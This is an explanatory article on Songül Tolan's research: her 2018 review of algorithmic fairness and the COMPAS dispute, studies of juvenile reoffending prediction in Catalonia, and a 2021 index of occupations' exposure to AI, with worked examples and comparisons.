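# Songül Tolan's research on algorithmic fairness and on which occupations are exposed to AI

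## Tolan's work at the Joint Research Centre and her 2018 review of algorithmic fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions about people treat different groups justly, and how to measure this. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose among applicants, and some courts to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Songül Tolan, an economist, reviewed the subject in 2018 at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. With colleagues, she also studied reoffending predictions for young people in Catalonia, measured which occupations AI research is relevant to, and took part in technical work for the EU's AI Act.

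Tolan worked in labour economics before she studied algorithmic fairness. She defended her doctoral thesis, on partial retirement, student aid and the labour market, at the Freie Universität Berlin in November 2017, according to DIW Berlin's *Songül Tolan has successfully defended her dissertation* (2017). At the time, she worked in the public economics department of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute. RePEc's author page *Songuel Tolan* lists early papers on how patience shapes educational choices and on crop loss and child health in rural Mexico.

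Tolan's AI research was part of HUMAINT, a JRC project in Seville on how machine intelligence affects human behaviour. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* announced a three-year interdisciplinary project. Tolan co-wrote its 2021 report, *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021), which describes a mix of behavioural studies, machine learning and statistics. The project continued beyond its first term, and the European Commission's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* page, updated in March 2026, presents an established team that contributes to EU policy on AI. The think tank Bruegel's profile, *Songül Tolan*, lists her as a JRC researcher, and a computer science bibliography, also titled *Songül Tolan*, includes papers of hers up to June 2025. JRC papers carry a notice that they do not state Commission policy, so the views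 in the 2018 review are Tolan's own.

### Bias, fairness and the COMPAS dispute

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) is a 24-page working paper from December 2018 that surveys other researchers' results. Tolan begins by distinguishing bias from fairness, two words that people mix up in everyday speech. Bias is a technical term for a systematic deviation from a true state, as when a statistical estimate keeps missing the true value however much data goes into it. Fairness is a normative concept. Following European law, she counts a decision as fair if it does not discriminate against people for belonging to a protected group, which is a group sharing a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person differently because of her group. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule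 that leads to different outcomes for different groups. Better data can in principle correct a bias, but no amount of data can settle how many harmless people a court may detain to stop one more offender.

Measuring fairness starts with comparing predictions to outcomes. For a tool that labels defendants high or low risk, this comparison yields a table of four counts, called a confusion matrix, which shows how many reoffenders and non-reoffenders were given each label. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. Predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffended.

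Tolan's main example is COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, over two years, and counts every score above 4 as higher risk. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants (Tolan quotes 42% and 22%). Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

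Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffend about equally often. ProPublica's own figures give the company some support. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

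So the two sides agreed on most of the facts but held COMPAS to different standards. ProPublica wanted error-rate balance, which requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for every group. Northpointe, according to Tolan, wanted calibration, which requires people with the same risk score to reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

### Why the criteria conflict

An invented example shows why a tool can meet one side's standard of fairness and fail the other's. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend.

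| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Reoffenders missed | 20 | 8 |
| Non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 non-reoffenders in group A and 8 of the 80 in group B. Non-reoffenders in group A are thus four times as likely to get the high-risk label, though the label is equally reliable in both groups.

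Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. With p for the base rate, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

At a given predictive value, the number of reoffenders the tool catches determines how many people it flags in total, and so how many it flags wrongly. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate. The formula gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40%, for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. If a tool catches some reoffenders and wrongly flags some other people, its FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups that have the same PPV but different p. In the COMPAS data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one of the two error rates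 had to differ between the groups at any cutoff where the predictive values matched.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for scores instead of labels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for reoffenders and also for non-reoffenders, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

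One of Tolan's footnotes mistakenly treats calibration and predictive parity (equal predictive value) as two names for one criterion. Chouldechova defines them separately: predictive parity concerns only the people above the cutoff, while calibration concerns every score. The invented tool has predictive parity but is not calibrated, because 20 of the 50 people it labels low risk in group A reoffend, compared with 8 of 80 in group B. A calibrated score can also lack predictive parity if one group's flagged members cluster at higher scores than the other's. The mistake does not affect Tolan's conclusion, since each criterion conflicts with balanced errors when base rates differ.

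When a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the imbalance means that non-reoffenders in one group serve longer sentences on average than those in the other. Chouldechova shows that this average difference equals the long sentence minus the short one, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With sentences of twelve and six months, non-reoffenders in group A would serve 1.8 months more on average than those in group B.

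### Weaknesses of each definition

Both standards from the COMPAS dispute can be abused. Tolan notes that an authority can lower its false positive rate by arresting more innocent people and labelling them low risk. If the police arrested 50 more harmless members of group A and the tool labelled them all low risk, the rate in A would fall from 40% to 20%, but nobody would be better off. Calibration often holds by default when the data are rich enough to reveal group membership, so requiring it may change little in existing practice. It can also be manipulated, because a scorer can discard information that separates good risks from bad ones and still appear calibrated. Tolan cites a comparison with redlining, the historical practice of refusing credit based on neighbourhood.

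Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of every group, regardless of outcomes. The invented tool fails because it flags half of A and a fifth of B. A decision-maker can meet this criterion by selecting people carefully in one group and at random in the other. The people released at random then reoffend more often, which seems to confirm that their group was dangerous. This can happen unintentionally, because a model trained on fewer cases from one group will predict less accurately for that group. Demographic parity also assumes that groups do not differ in the features that matter, which Tolan thinks is often false because their histories have been so different. A conditional version compares only people with the same "legitimate" characteristics, which someone has to choose.

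That decision is also the weak point of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar predictions. Formally, the distance between two people's predictions must not exceed the distance between their characteristics. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the definition in 2012, left open how to choose the characteristics and the measure of distance. Depending on those choices, two defendants with the same record but different family circumstances may count as similar or different.

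### Why hiding sensitive attributes does not help

Tolan argues that leaving sex, race and similar attributes out of a model does not prevent indirect discrimination, because other features can act as proxies for them, and in large datasets some almost always do. Using the attribute in training but withholding it during prediction does not solve the problem either if the remaining features still carry the same information.

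Leaving sex out of a risk score can even make the score unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a score that doesn't account for sex overstates women's risk. In ProPublica's figures, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Adjusting the score for sex would correct this.

EU law protects people against both direct and indirect discrimination, allowing exceptions only case by case, and these protections can conflict. Equalising error rates between groups with different base rates requires a different cutoff for each group, which risks direct discrimination because people are held to different standards based on their group membership. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, also restricts profiling based on sensitive data. Read narrowly, this restriction covers attributes such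 as race. A broad reading also includes features correlated with those attributes, such as a postcode. Borrowers also have reason to withhold such details from a lender who might misuse them. Tolan points to a proposed protocol that would let a regulator certify a model while the sensitive data stay encrypted, but she notes that someone would have to decide who performs such audits and who pays for them. The EU AI Act later added its own rule on sensitive data.

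Her case is stronger for checking a model than for running one, because nobody can calculate the rates in the table above without knowing who belongs to which group. The statistics don't settle whether a court should then set different cutoffs for men and women, which is a moral and legal question.

### Where the bias comes from

All the criteria that use outcomes assume that the recorded outcomes are true, and Tolan gives several reasons to doubt those records. One is the problem of selective labels, which arises because courts observe new crimes only by defendants whom judges released. Judges may have jailed the others for unrecorded reasons, so a model cannot safely infer what those people would have done. Researchers can partly address this where courts assign cases to judges at random, because lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have held.

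Another is measurement, because records show rearrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, its members will appear to reoffend more often even if their conduct is the same, and a model can be perfectly calibrated to that distorted record. Some researchers count only violent offences, for which arrest seems a better guide to conduct. The only remedy Tolan reports is better measurement. Proxy variables are even harder to remove, because the features most useful for prediction may also reveal a person's group.

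Developers also make choices when they select the data, the features and the outcome to predict. A tool like COMPAS predicts only reoffending, while a judge may also weigh deterrence, rehabilitation and fitting punishment. Relying on the tool can therefore narrow the aims of sentencing even if nobody has argued for that change. Predictions can also create feedback by helping to bring about the outcomes they forecast. A prison term makes it harder to return to ordinary life, and a refused loan makes it harder to build the finances needed to get the next one. Tolan and colleagues examined some of these concerns using real records in their work on Catalonia.

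### Choosing a criterion case by case

Tolan concludes that no general solution exists, because the criteria conflict and each has flaws, and that the choice must depend on the setting. She offers five questions: who the stakeholders are, what role each has, what immediate burdens each bears, what the long-term consequences are, and whether legal or moral foundations already exist. In criminal justice, this means considering public safety and the cost of prisons along with the burdens on defendants.

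A regulator that supervises many systems could fairly object that a case-by-case rule gives it no test a developer can fail, since each company can pick the criterion its product already meets. Tolan recommends procedural safeguards. Developers should work with experts in the field concerned and make their systems explainable enough for people to challenge, and audits should recur, because "no algorithm can be fair forever without readjustments". These steps would make the choice of criterion explicit but would not settle it, since the five questions do not rank public safety against wrongful detention, and two honest auditors could answer them differently. A legislature could still fix one criterion for sentencing and another for credit without contradicting the proofs, which would give the regulator a test within each field.

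Later research has made such choices easier to state. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) builds a fairness criterion from four decisions: what counts as a benefit to the people affected, which groups to compare, what gives someone a claim to the benefit, and what pattern of distribution is just. For example, if release is the benefit, not reoffending gives someone a claim to it, and groups A and B should be treated equally, then the criterion is equal false positive rates. Baumann (2025) derives criteria for particular domains, including insurance pricing.

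## Predicting reoffending by young people in Catalonia: the 2019 study and its follow-up

In 2019 Tolan and three colleagues, including Marius Miron, also at the JRC, used real records to test some of the problems her review had described. Their paper, *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, compared two ways of predicting which young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend: a checklist that professionals already used, and machine learning, in which a program works out from past cases how much weight to give each fact about a person. It won the best paper award at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, according to Tolan and Miron's blog post, *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*. A follow-up by the same team, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2021), looked for the causes of what they had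 found. Tolan and Miron contributed equally to both papers.

### The checklist and the data

The checklist is called SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. A professional rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high. They cover the young person's history, character and surroundings, and include earlier violence, substance abuse and poor parental management. The manual gives benchmarks for the ratings. For example, having no earlier violent acts is rated low, one or two moderate, and three or more high. The professional also records whether each of six protective factors, such as a positive attitude, is present. The risk factor ratings are added up to give the SAVRY sum, which is at most 48. The professional then makes a final judgement of low, moderate or high risk, which need not follow the sum.

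The data cover all 4,753 young people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's juvenile justice system in 2010 for crimes committed between the ages of 12 and 17. Professionals had assessed 855 of them with SAVRY, and the comparison uses only this group, whose risk of violence was higher on average. By the end of 2015, 321 of the 855 had reoffended. The assessments took place near the end of the sentence and did not decide who went free, so the researchers could observe the later conduct of everyone in the sample. This avoids the selective labels problem that Tolan had described in her review.

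### How well each method predicted

The researchers gave their models three sets of information. The first contained static features, which a defendant cannot change, such as sex, nationality, age at the time of the crime and number of earlier offences. The second contained everything from the SAVRY assessment, including the expert's final judgement. Many SAVRY items, such as substance abuse, are dynamic, meaning they can change, but the checklist also records past violence. The third set combined the first two.

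The team used cross-validation to avoid testing a model on people it had learned from. They split the sample into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. Within the training data, they held back a tenth to tune the model's settings. They repeated the procedure with different random splits, 50 times in the 2019 study and 20 times in the follow-up.

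They measured predictive performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUC, 2019 study | AUC, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| SAVRY sum | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expert's final judgement | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Best model, SAVRY information only | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Best model, static features only | 0.70 | 0.72 |
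| Best model, both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

In the 2019 study, models that had only SAVRY information did no better than the experts, even though those models also used the experts' verdicts. The gain over the experts therefore came from the static features. The follow-up softens this conclusion because its SAVRY-only models reached 0.69, but static features alone still predicted better. In both papers, logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight, did about as well as a more complex neural network.

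### Who bore the errors

To compare errors, the team turned each score into a high-risk or low-risk label. They chose the cutoff that gave the highest average of the share of reoffenders labeled high-risk and the share of non-reoffenders labeled low-risk. They then divided each group's false positive rate by that of a reference group, and did the same with false negative rates. They treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from US law and has no legal force in Catalonia.

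Among young people who did not reoffend, the models flagged foreigners at almost twice the rate of Spanish nationals, and men at a higher rate than women. In the follow-up, logistic regression with static features wrongly flagged men at three or four times the rate of women. The SAVRY sum stayed within the acceptable range for both nationality and sex, while the experts wrongly flagged women somewhat less often than men.

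Reoffending rates differed widely between groups. In the sample, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffended, as did 32% of Spanish nationals and 46% of foreigners. Among Maghrebis, whose families come from north-west Africa, the rate was 55%. Chouldechova had proved that fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ, and with gaps this large, that conflict was bound to appear in some form.

Models that used only SAVRY information had no direct access to sex or nationality, yet their error ratios for Maghrebis still fell outside the acceptable range. In the 2019 results, the SAVRY sum also wrongly flagged Maghrebis too often, and the experts' judgement was worse on this measure. The follow-up describes the disparity as close to the limit. The 2019 paper's summary that SAVRY is "in general fair" therefore holds for foreigners as a whole, but not clearly for Maghrebis, the group with the highest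 base rate.

SAVRY is better balanced because foreigners and Spaniards had similar average scores, 16.3 and 15.3 points respectively. Foreigners scored higher on some items, such as delinquent friends, and Spaniards on others, such as attention problems. But a one-point difference in scores can account for only a small part of the 14-percentage-point gap in reoffending. Foreigners must therefore have reoffended more often, on average, than Spaniards with the same SAVRY sum, which means the sum would be poorly calibrated.

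A tool with no predictive value can also have balanced errors. A coin toss, with an AUC of 0.5, would wrongly flag half the non-reoffenders and miss half the reoffenders in every group. SAVRY predicts better than a coin toss, but the less closely a score tracks reoffending, the less it will reflect group differences in reoffending. Tolan and colleagues rightly present their result as a trade-off between prediction and fairness. The result does not show that human judgement is fairer than an equally accurate model.

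### What the models relied on

The team also examined which features most affected the predictions, using the model's weights for logistic regression. In the 2019 model that used all the information, being Maghrebi raised the predicted chance of reoffending by about 15 percentage points, other things equal, and being female lowered it by about 20. The expert's verdict was the only SAVRY feature among the ten most important.

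They used LIME, a method that approximates a complex model with a simple one around each prediction, to interpret the neural network. Nationality and sex ranked as the most important features. In the follow-up, which used LIME for both models, static features again ranked highest, making up all ten of the leading features in the logistic regression and nine of the ten in the neural network.

This matters in juvenile justice because the system aims to help young people change. A young person can stop using drugs or return to school, but doing so will barely change a score built mostly on nationality and past offences. The follow-up calls a system coercive if it relies only on facts that can't be changed.

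### Testing two possible causes

In the follow-up, the team altered the training data in two ways to test whether the disparities would disappear. They did not recommend these changes as remedies.

The researchers first tested whether unequal base rates caused the disparity. They added sampled cases to the training data until both groups reoffended at the same rate. In the full sample, for example, adding 146 duplicate cases of foreigners who did not reoffend would lower the foreign base rate from 46% to 32%. If unequal base rates were the cause, a model trained on the altered data should treat the groups more evenly.

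The second test used learning fair representations, a method Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013. It re-encodes each person's data to remove information about group membership, including traces of it in other features. The test was meant to show whether the disparity comes from features that reveal a person's sex or nationality.

| | Equalised base rates | Fair representations |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of AUC | about 0.01 | about 0.06 |
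| Effect on disparities | reduced, sometimes reversed | reduced, sometimes reversed |
| Leading features afterwards | still mostly static | SAVRY items |

Both changes reduced the disparities when the models used static features, so both suspected causes played a part, but neither change guaranteed fairness. With static features alone, some corrected models overcorrected and wrongly flagged women more often than men. Equalising the rates for foreigners as a whole still left Maghrebis outside the acceptable range, and one corrected neural network favoured Latin Americans over Spaniards. Equalising base rates helped much less when the models used only SAVRY information, which suggests that base rates were not the only cause.

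Some of the improvement came from wrongly flagging more Spaniards, the group that had previously had fewer such errors. In the models with all the information, fair representations improved the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates by raising the rate for Spaniards, while foreigners who did not reoffend were no less likely to be flagged.

After the team equalised base rates for sex or nationality, that attribute still ranked at or near the top for feature importance. After they applied fair representations, the ten top-ranked features were all SAVRY items, but their importance scores were almost identical, so their order means little. The corrected models scored at most 0.66, no better than the experts, so removing group information also removed the accuracy gain that had been the main reason to consider machine learning.

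Miron and colleagues conclude that developers should understand why a model is unfair before forcing it to satisfy a metric. Their results support this, since a developer who checked only the ratio for foreigners could have missed the remaining disparity for Maghrebis and the extra errors for Spaniards.

### How far the results can be trusted

Both papers measure reoffending by rearrest, so the uneven policing that Tolan had warned of in her review could inflate the recorded reoffending rate for Maghrebis. Tolan and her co-authors acknowledge this, but reply in the follow-up that the comparison remains relevant as long as real systems would learn from similar records. This is a good defence of the claim that such a model would produce unequal errors, but it does not show that the groups' conduct differed as much as their records. The true errors could be worse than the measured ones, because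 a prediction of reoffending counts as correct even if the police later arrest the person for something they did not do. Berk, in *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments*, similarly separates an algorithm's performance from bias in its training data and in how officials act on its output.

A second difficulty is that SAVRY assesses the risk of violence, while both papers describe the outcome as reoffending and mention no restriction to violent crimes. The models were trained on this outcome and SAVRY was not, which may explain some of their advantage. Earlier reviews of many studies put SAVRY's typical AUC at 0.71, as high as that of the best model in the 2019 paper. Neither paper addresses this mismatch, and a fairer test would compare how well both methods predict violent reoffending.

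Some of the groups are also small. The sample included only 108 women, of whom 22 reoffended, so one more missed reoffender would raise the false negative rate for women by almost five percentage points. The Maghrebi false positive rate is based on 57 people. The error bars in both papers reflect the random splits of the data and do not show how much the results would vary with a different group of young people. By a standard formula, an AUC near 0.7 in a sample of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. The models probably do outperform the experts, but by an uncertain margin. To check whether Spanish men, the largest group, were driving the results, the authors let the models treat features differently by group and found no substantial change.

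The models may not work as well on later cases either. Everyone in the sample finished a sentence in 2010, and the top-ranked feature in the 2019 logistic regression was the year of the crime. In this sample, that year partly reflects how long the case and sentence took, but the link would be different for people released in another year. Cross-validation within one release year cannot detect this problem. The follow-up calls for tests on newer data and in other places.

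### When people see the algorithm's forecast

In practice, a professional would see a model's forecast and then decide. Tolan helped study this situation in an experiment on RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's Justice Department uses for prison inmates. The experiment, reported in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the original. By the time the paper appeared, Tolan had left the JRC for Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs.

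Of the 609 participants, 541 were recruited online and 68 were students and professionals in data science, criminology and related fields, some of whom used RisCanvi at work. After three practice cases, each participant estimated how likely each of 11 released prisoners was to return to prison for a new violent crime within two years. The researchers had built the cases by mixing details from similar inmates. Control groups worked without the algorithm, while the other participants saw its forecast after making their first estimate and could then change their estimate.

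Participants' predictions generally improved when they revised them. In the second online round, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67 for those who saw risks as percentages. Among professionals from the prison field who saw the same format, it rose from 0.64 to 0.77 in one group and from 0.55 to 0.70 in another, which had only six people.

In the second online round, the control group, which had no help from the algorithm, scored 0.65, only 0.02 below the supported group's final score. Few of the differences between supported and control groups were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first estimates, which would exaggerate their improvement. The algorithm alone scored 0.75 on these cases, better than the online participants who had its help. Only three of the 11 cases were reoffenders, so each person's AUC is based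 on just 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender.

Prison professionals revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for online participants and 13% for data scientists. In discussion groups, the professionals rejected full automation but valued the tool for training and for checking difficult cases. They said they sometimes adjusted their ratings of items so that the final score matched their view of the person. If professionals do the same with SAVRY, its items do not give a model independent evidence for improving predictions. The experiment measured accuracy but did not compare errors across nationalities, so it does not show whether human oversight would reduce the disparities in the juvenile data.

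Research on human judgement in courts is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a comparison in which an American pretrial tool made more errors than judges did, and more often wrongly predicted reoffending. It also describes a simulation for Virginia in which following an algorithm's advice would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

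### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Later studies of young offenders confirm that machine learning predicts moderately well, but they give little reason to expect large gains. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026), in *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, searched four databases for studies that linked machine learning to a structured juvenile risk tool. Only five qualified, including the Catalan follow-up. The best models in these studies had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.75, and gains over the comparison methods ranged from zero to 0.09.

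The Catalan study had the largest gain and the smallest sample. Its best model scored 0.09 higher than the SAVRY sum, but only 0.07 higher than the experts' judgement. In the largest study, which covered 227,451 cases from the United States, a combination of several models scored 0.72 and ordinary logistic regression scored 0.71. In Japan, a model scored 0.08 higher than the official tool. These results suggest that fitting the weights to local data often helps more than using a complicated algorithm, although a study from Singapore found a gain of 0.05 over logistic regression.

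There is much less evidence on fairness. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui found that researchers rarely tested for differences between groups, and all the disparities the two describe come from the Catalan study. Juvenile courts in the United States widely use risk tools, and *Community Context and Risk Assessment* (2025) addresses the concern that the tools' indicators reflect racial and neighbourhood disadvantage.

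Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction*, penalised a neural network during training whenever its error rates for men and women diverged. Tolan and colleagues had discussed this kind of correction in 2019 but had not tried it. The new study used data from Bulgaria and Greece and an artificial dataset modelled on Portuguese statistics. The penalty substantially reduced the disparities but moderately reduced accuracy. Before the correction, the model was biased against women in all three datasets, whereas in Catalonia false alarms had affected men more. A court therefore cannot infer from the Catalan results which group a model would disadvantage in its own cases.

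## The 2021 index of occupations' exposure to AI and how it compares with others

Tolan, who had trained in labour economics, also joined a project that produced an AI exposure index, which ranks occupations by how relevant AI is to the work involved. Such indices differ mainly in how they judge what AI can do. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) judged this by looking at where AI researchers were putting their effort.

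Tolan, Annarosa Pesole, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Enrique Fernández-Macías and Emilia Gómez worked at the JRC, and the sixth author, José Hernández-Orallo, worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València. They combined a list of 14 cognitive abilities, which Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold had introduced in 2019, with an earlier classification of work tasks by Fernández-Macías and Martina Bisello. They first did so in a conference paper led by Martínez-Plumed, *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020).

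### Why abilities sit between tasks and benchmarks

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard tests such as recognising objects in a set of photographs. Few benchmarks resemble anything in a job description. Hardly any job involves playing the board game Go, but playing it well requires memory and planning, as many jobs do. The team therefore linked job tasks and benchmarks to abilities instead of matching them directly. Understanding language, for example, helps with writing emails and advising customers. This means the index can show that AI is relevant to a task before anyone has built a product for it.

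| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| People | Communication; emotion and self-control; mind modelling and social interaction; metacognition (judging one's own competence) |
| Ideas | Comprehension and expression; planning; memory; attention and search; conceptualisation and learning; quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Things | Sensorimotor interaction (perceiving and handling objects); navigation; visual processing; auditory processing |

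The list of abilities draws on psychology, research on animal cognition, and AI. It keeps two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. It leaves out skills, which people build from abilities through experience and knowledge. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* makes a similar case for abilities. It argues that because tasks will change quickly, AI needs general abilities to gain an economic advantage over human labour.

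### The calculation

The calculation starts with figures for how much each occupation involves each of 59 tasks, from lifting people to writing reports. The team took these figures from two surveys of workers and from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They put all the figures on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the survey answers within 119 occupational groups.

Six annotators then decided which abilities each task needs. They were told to count an ability only if every instance of the task inherently required it. After discussing the results, they repeated the exercise, and a measure of their consensus rose from 81% to 88%. An ability was assigned to a task if at least two of the six chose it. All six chose comprehension and communication for writing letters, for example, while only two chose "attention and search" for carrying heavy loads.

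The team assigned each task's intensity to every ability the task requires. If writing letters has an intensity of 0.8 in an occupation, that task contributes 0.8 to both comprehension and communication. The team averaged related tasks into 14 task indices so that a kind of work would not count for more just because the surveys ask more questions about it. They then added up each ability's values and divided by the occupation's total, so the 14 ability weights sum to 1.

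On the AI side, specialists marked which abilities each of 328 benchmarks requires. The team measured the activity around each benchmark by counting documents in AITopics, an archive of AI papers, news and blog posts. An ability's research intensity reflects the combined activity of the benchmarks that need it. With w for an occupation's ability weights and a for research intensities, the exposure score is:

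score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₄a₁₄

The team converted these scores into percentiles, with 1 for the most exposed occupation.

A made-up example with two abilities shows why the weights must sum to 1. Suppose research intensity is 0.6 for visual processing and 0.1 for sensorimotor interaction. A moderator who checks online images needs only visual processing and scores 0.6. A surgeon needs both equally and scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If each ability had a weight of 1, the surgeon would score 0.7, higher than the moderator, only because the job needs more abilities.

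Tolan and colleagues justify this step by arguing that combining abilities adds difficulty. But the score is a weighted average, so requiring another ability lowers the score only if that ability receives less research than the rest. If the intensity for sensorimotor interaction were 0.9, the surgeon would score 0.75, although combining the two abilities would be no easier.

Equation 3, as printed, does not match the method that the text describes. Under that method, the research intensity for an ability depends on the sum of b × r over all the benchmarks, where b is the activity around a benchmark and r is 1 if the benchmark needs the ability and 0 if it does not. The equation sums only r, so an obscure benchmark would count as much as a popular one. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2022), a five-page summary, also omits b.

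In an earlier version of the index, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues multiply the benchmark-ability table by the activity figures. Another earlier version, the working paper *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020), describes the same step in words. The 2021 article also reports how research intensity changed over time, which a fixed count of benchmarks could not show. The omission is therefore probably an error in the printed formula and not in the results. Both earlier versions also divide each benchmark's weight among the abilities it needs, a step that the 2021 article does not mention.

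### Which occupations rank high

Engineers, software developers, teachers and doctors rank high in exposure to AI, while waiters and cleaners rank near the bottom. The team tested how much the ranking depends on the annotators by lowering and raising their vote counts by one standard deviation.

| Occupation | Percentile | With lower counts | With higher counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
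| Software developers and analysts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| General office clerks | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Locomotive drivers | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Medical doctors | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hotel and restaurant managers | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

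The broad pattern holds in this test, but some occupations change position. Locomotive drivers move from near the top to the bottom quarter. Farmers who both grow crops and keep animals rank above doctors, at 0.87, but drop to 0.40 with higher counts.

Exposure rises with wages in earnings data from 12 EU countries. This differs from earlier computerisation, which according to some studies mainly displaced people in middle-paid jobs. Most of the exposure comes through abilities that deal with ideas, especially comprehension, conceptualisation, and attention and search. Most jobs also rely heavily on abilities that deal with people, but there was little AI research on those.

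The low scores for physical work are partly due to the method. Researchers were very active in computer vision, but the annotators rarely assigned visual processing to a task, because a task such as reading a manual can be done without sight, using braille. The task list also had no item for navigation, which may have lowered the scores of drivers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the model in reverse, going from jobs to benchmarks, and found that the benchmarks most relevant to work were mostly not the ones attracting research.

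### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

A percentile of 0.9 means that an occupation ranks above most others, not that AI can do 90% of the work. The index leaves out what AI costs compared with labour, whether firms reorganise to use it, and whether cheaper output raises demand. Tolan and colleagues think AI is more likely to help people in exposed occupations than to replace them, but the index doesn't distinguish between the two. Its link with wages therefore doesn't show how AI will affect income inequality, which may fall if AI replaces well-paid workers or grow if it makes them more productive.

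The 2020 working paper told readers not to fear AI "taking over our jobs". The 2021 article omits that reassurance but keeps the more cautious statement that AI's capacity to transform jobs is much more certain than its capacity to destroy them.

### How it compares with other early indices

Tolan and colleagues compared their ranking with three others. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used a rubric to judge how suitable tasks are for machine learning. Webb measured how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of job tasks. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), the most similar of the three, linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that jobs require.

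| Index | Evidence about AI | Rank correlation with the 2021 index |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Rubric for tasks | 0.307 |
| Webb | Patents | 0.372 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Benchmark progress | 0.455 |

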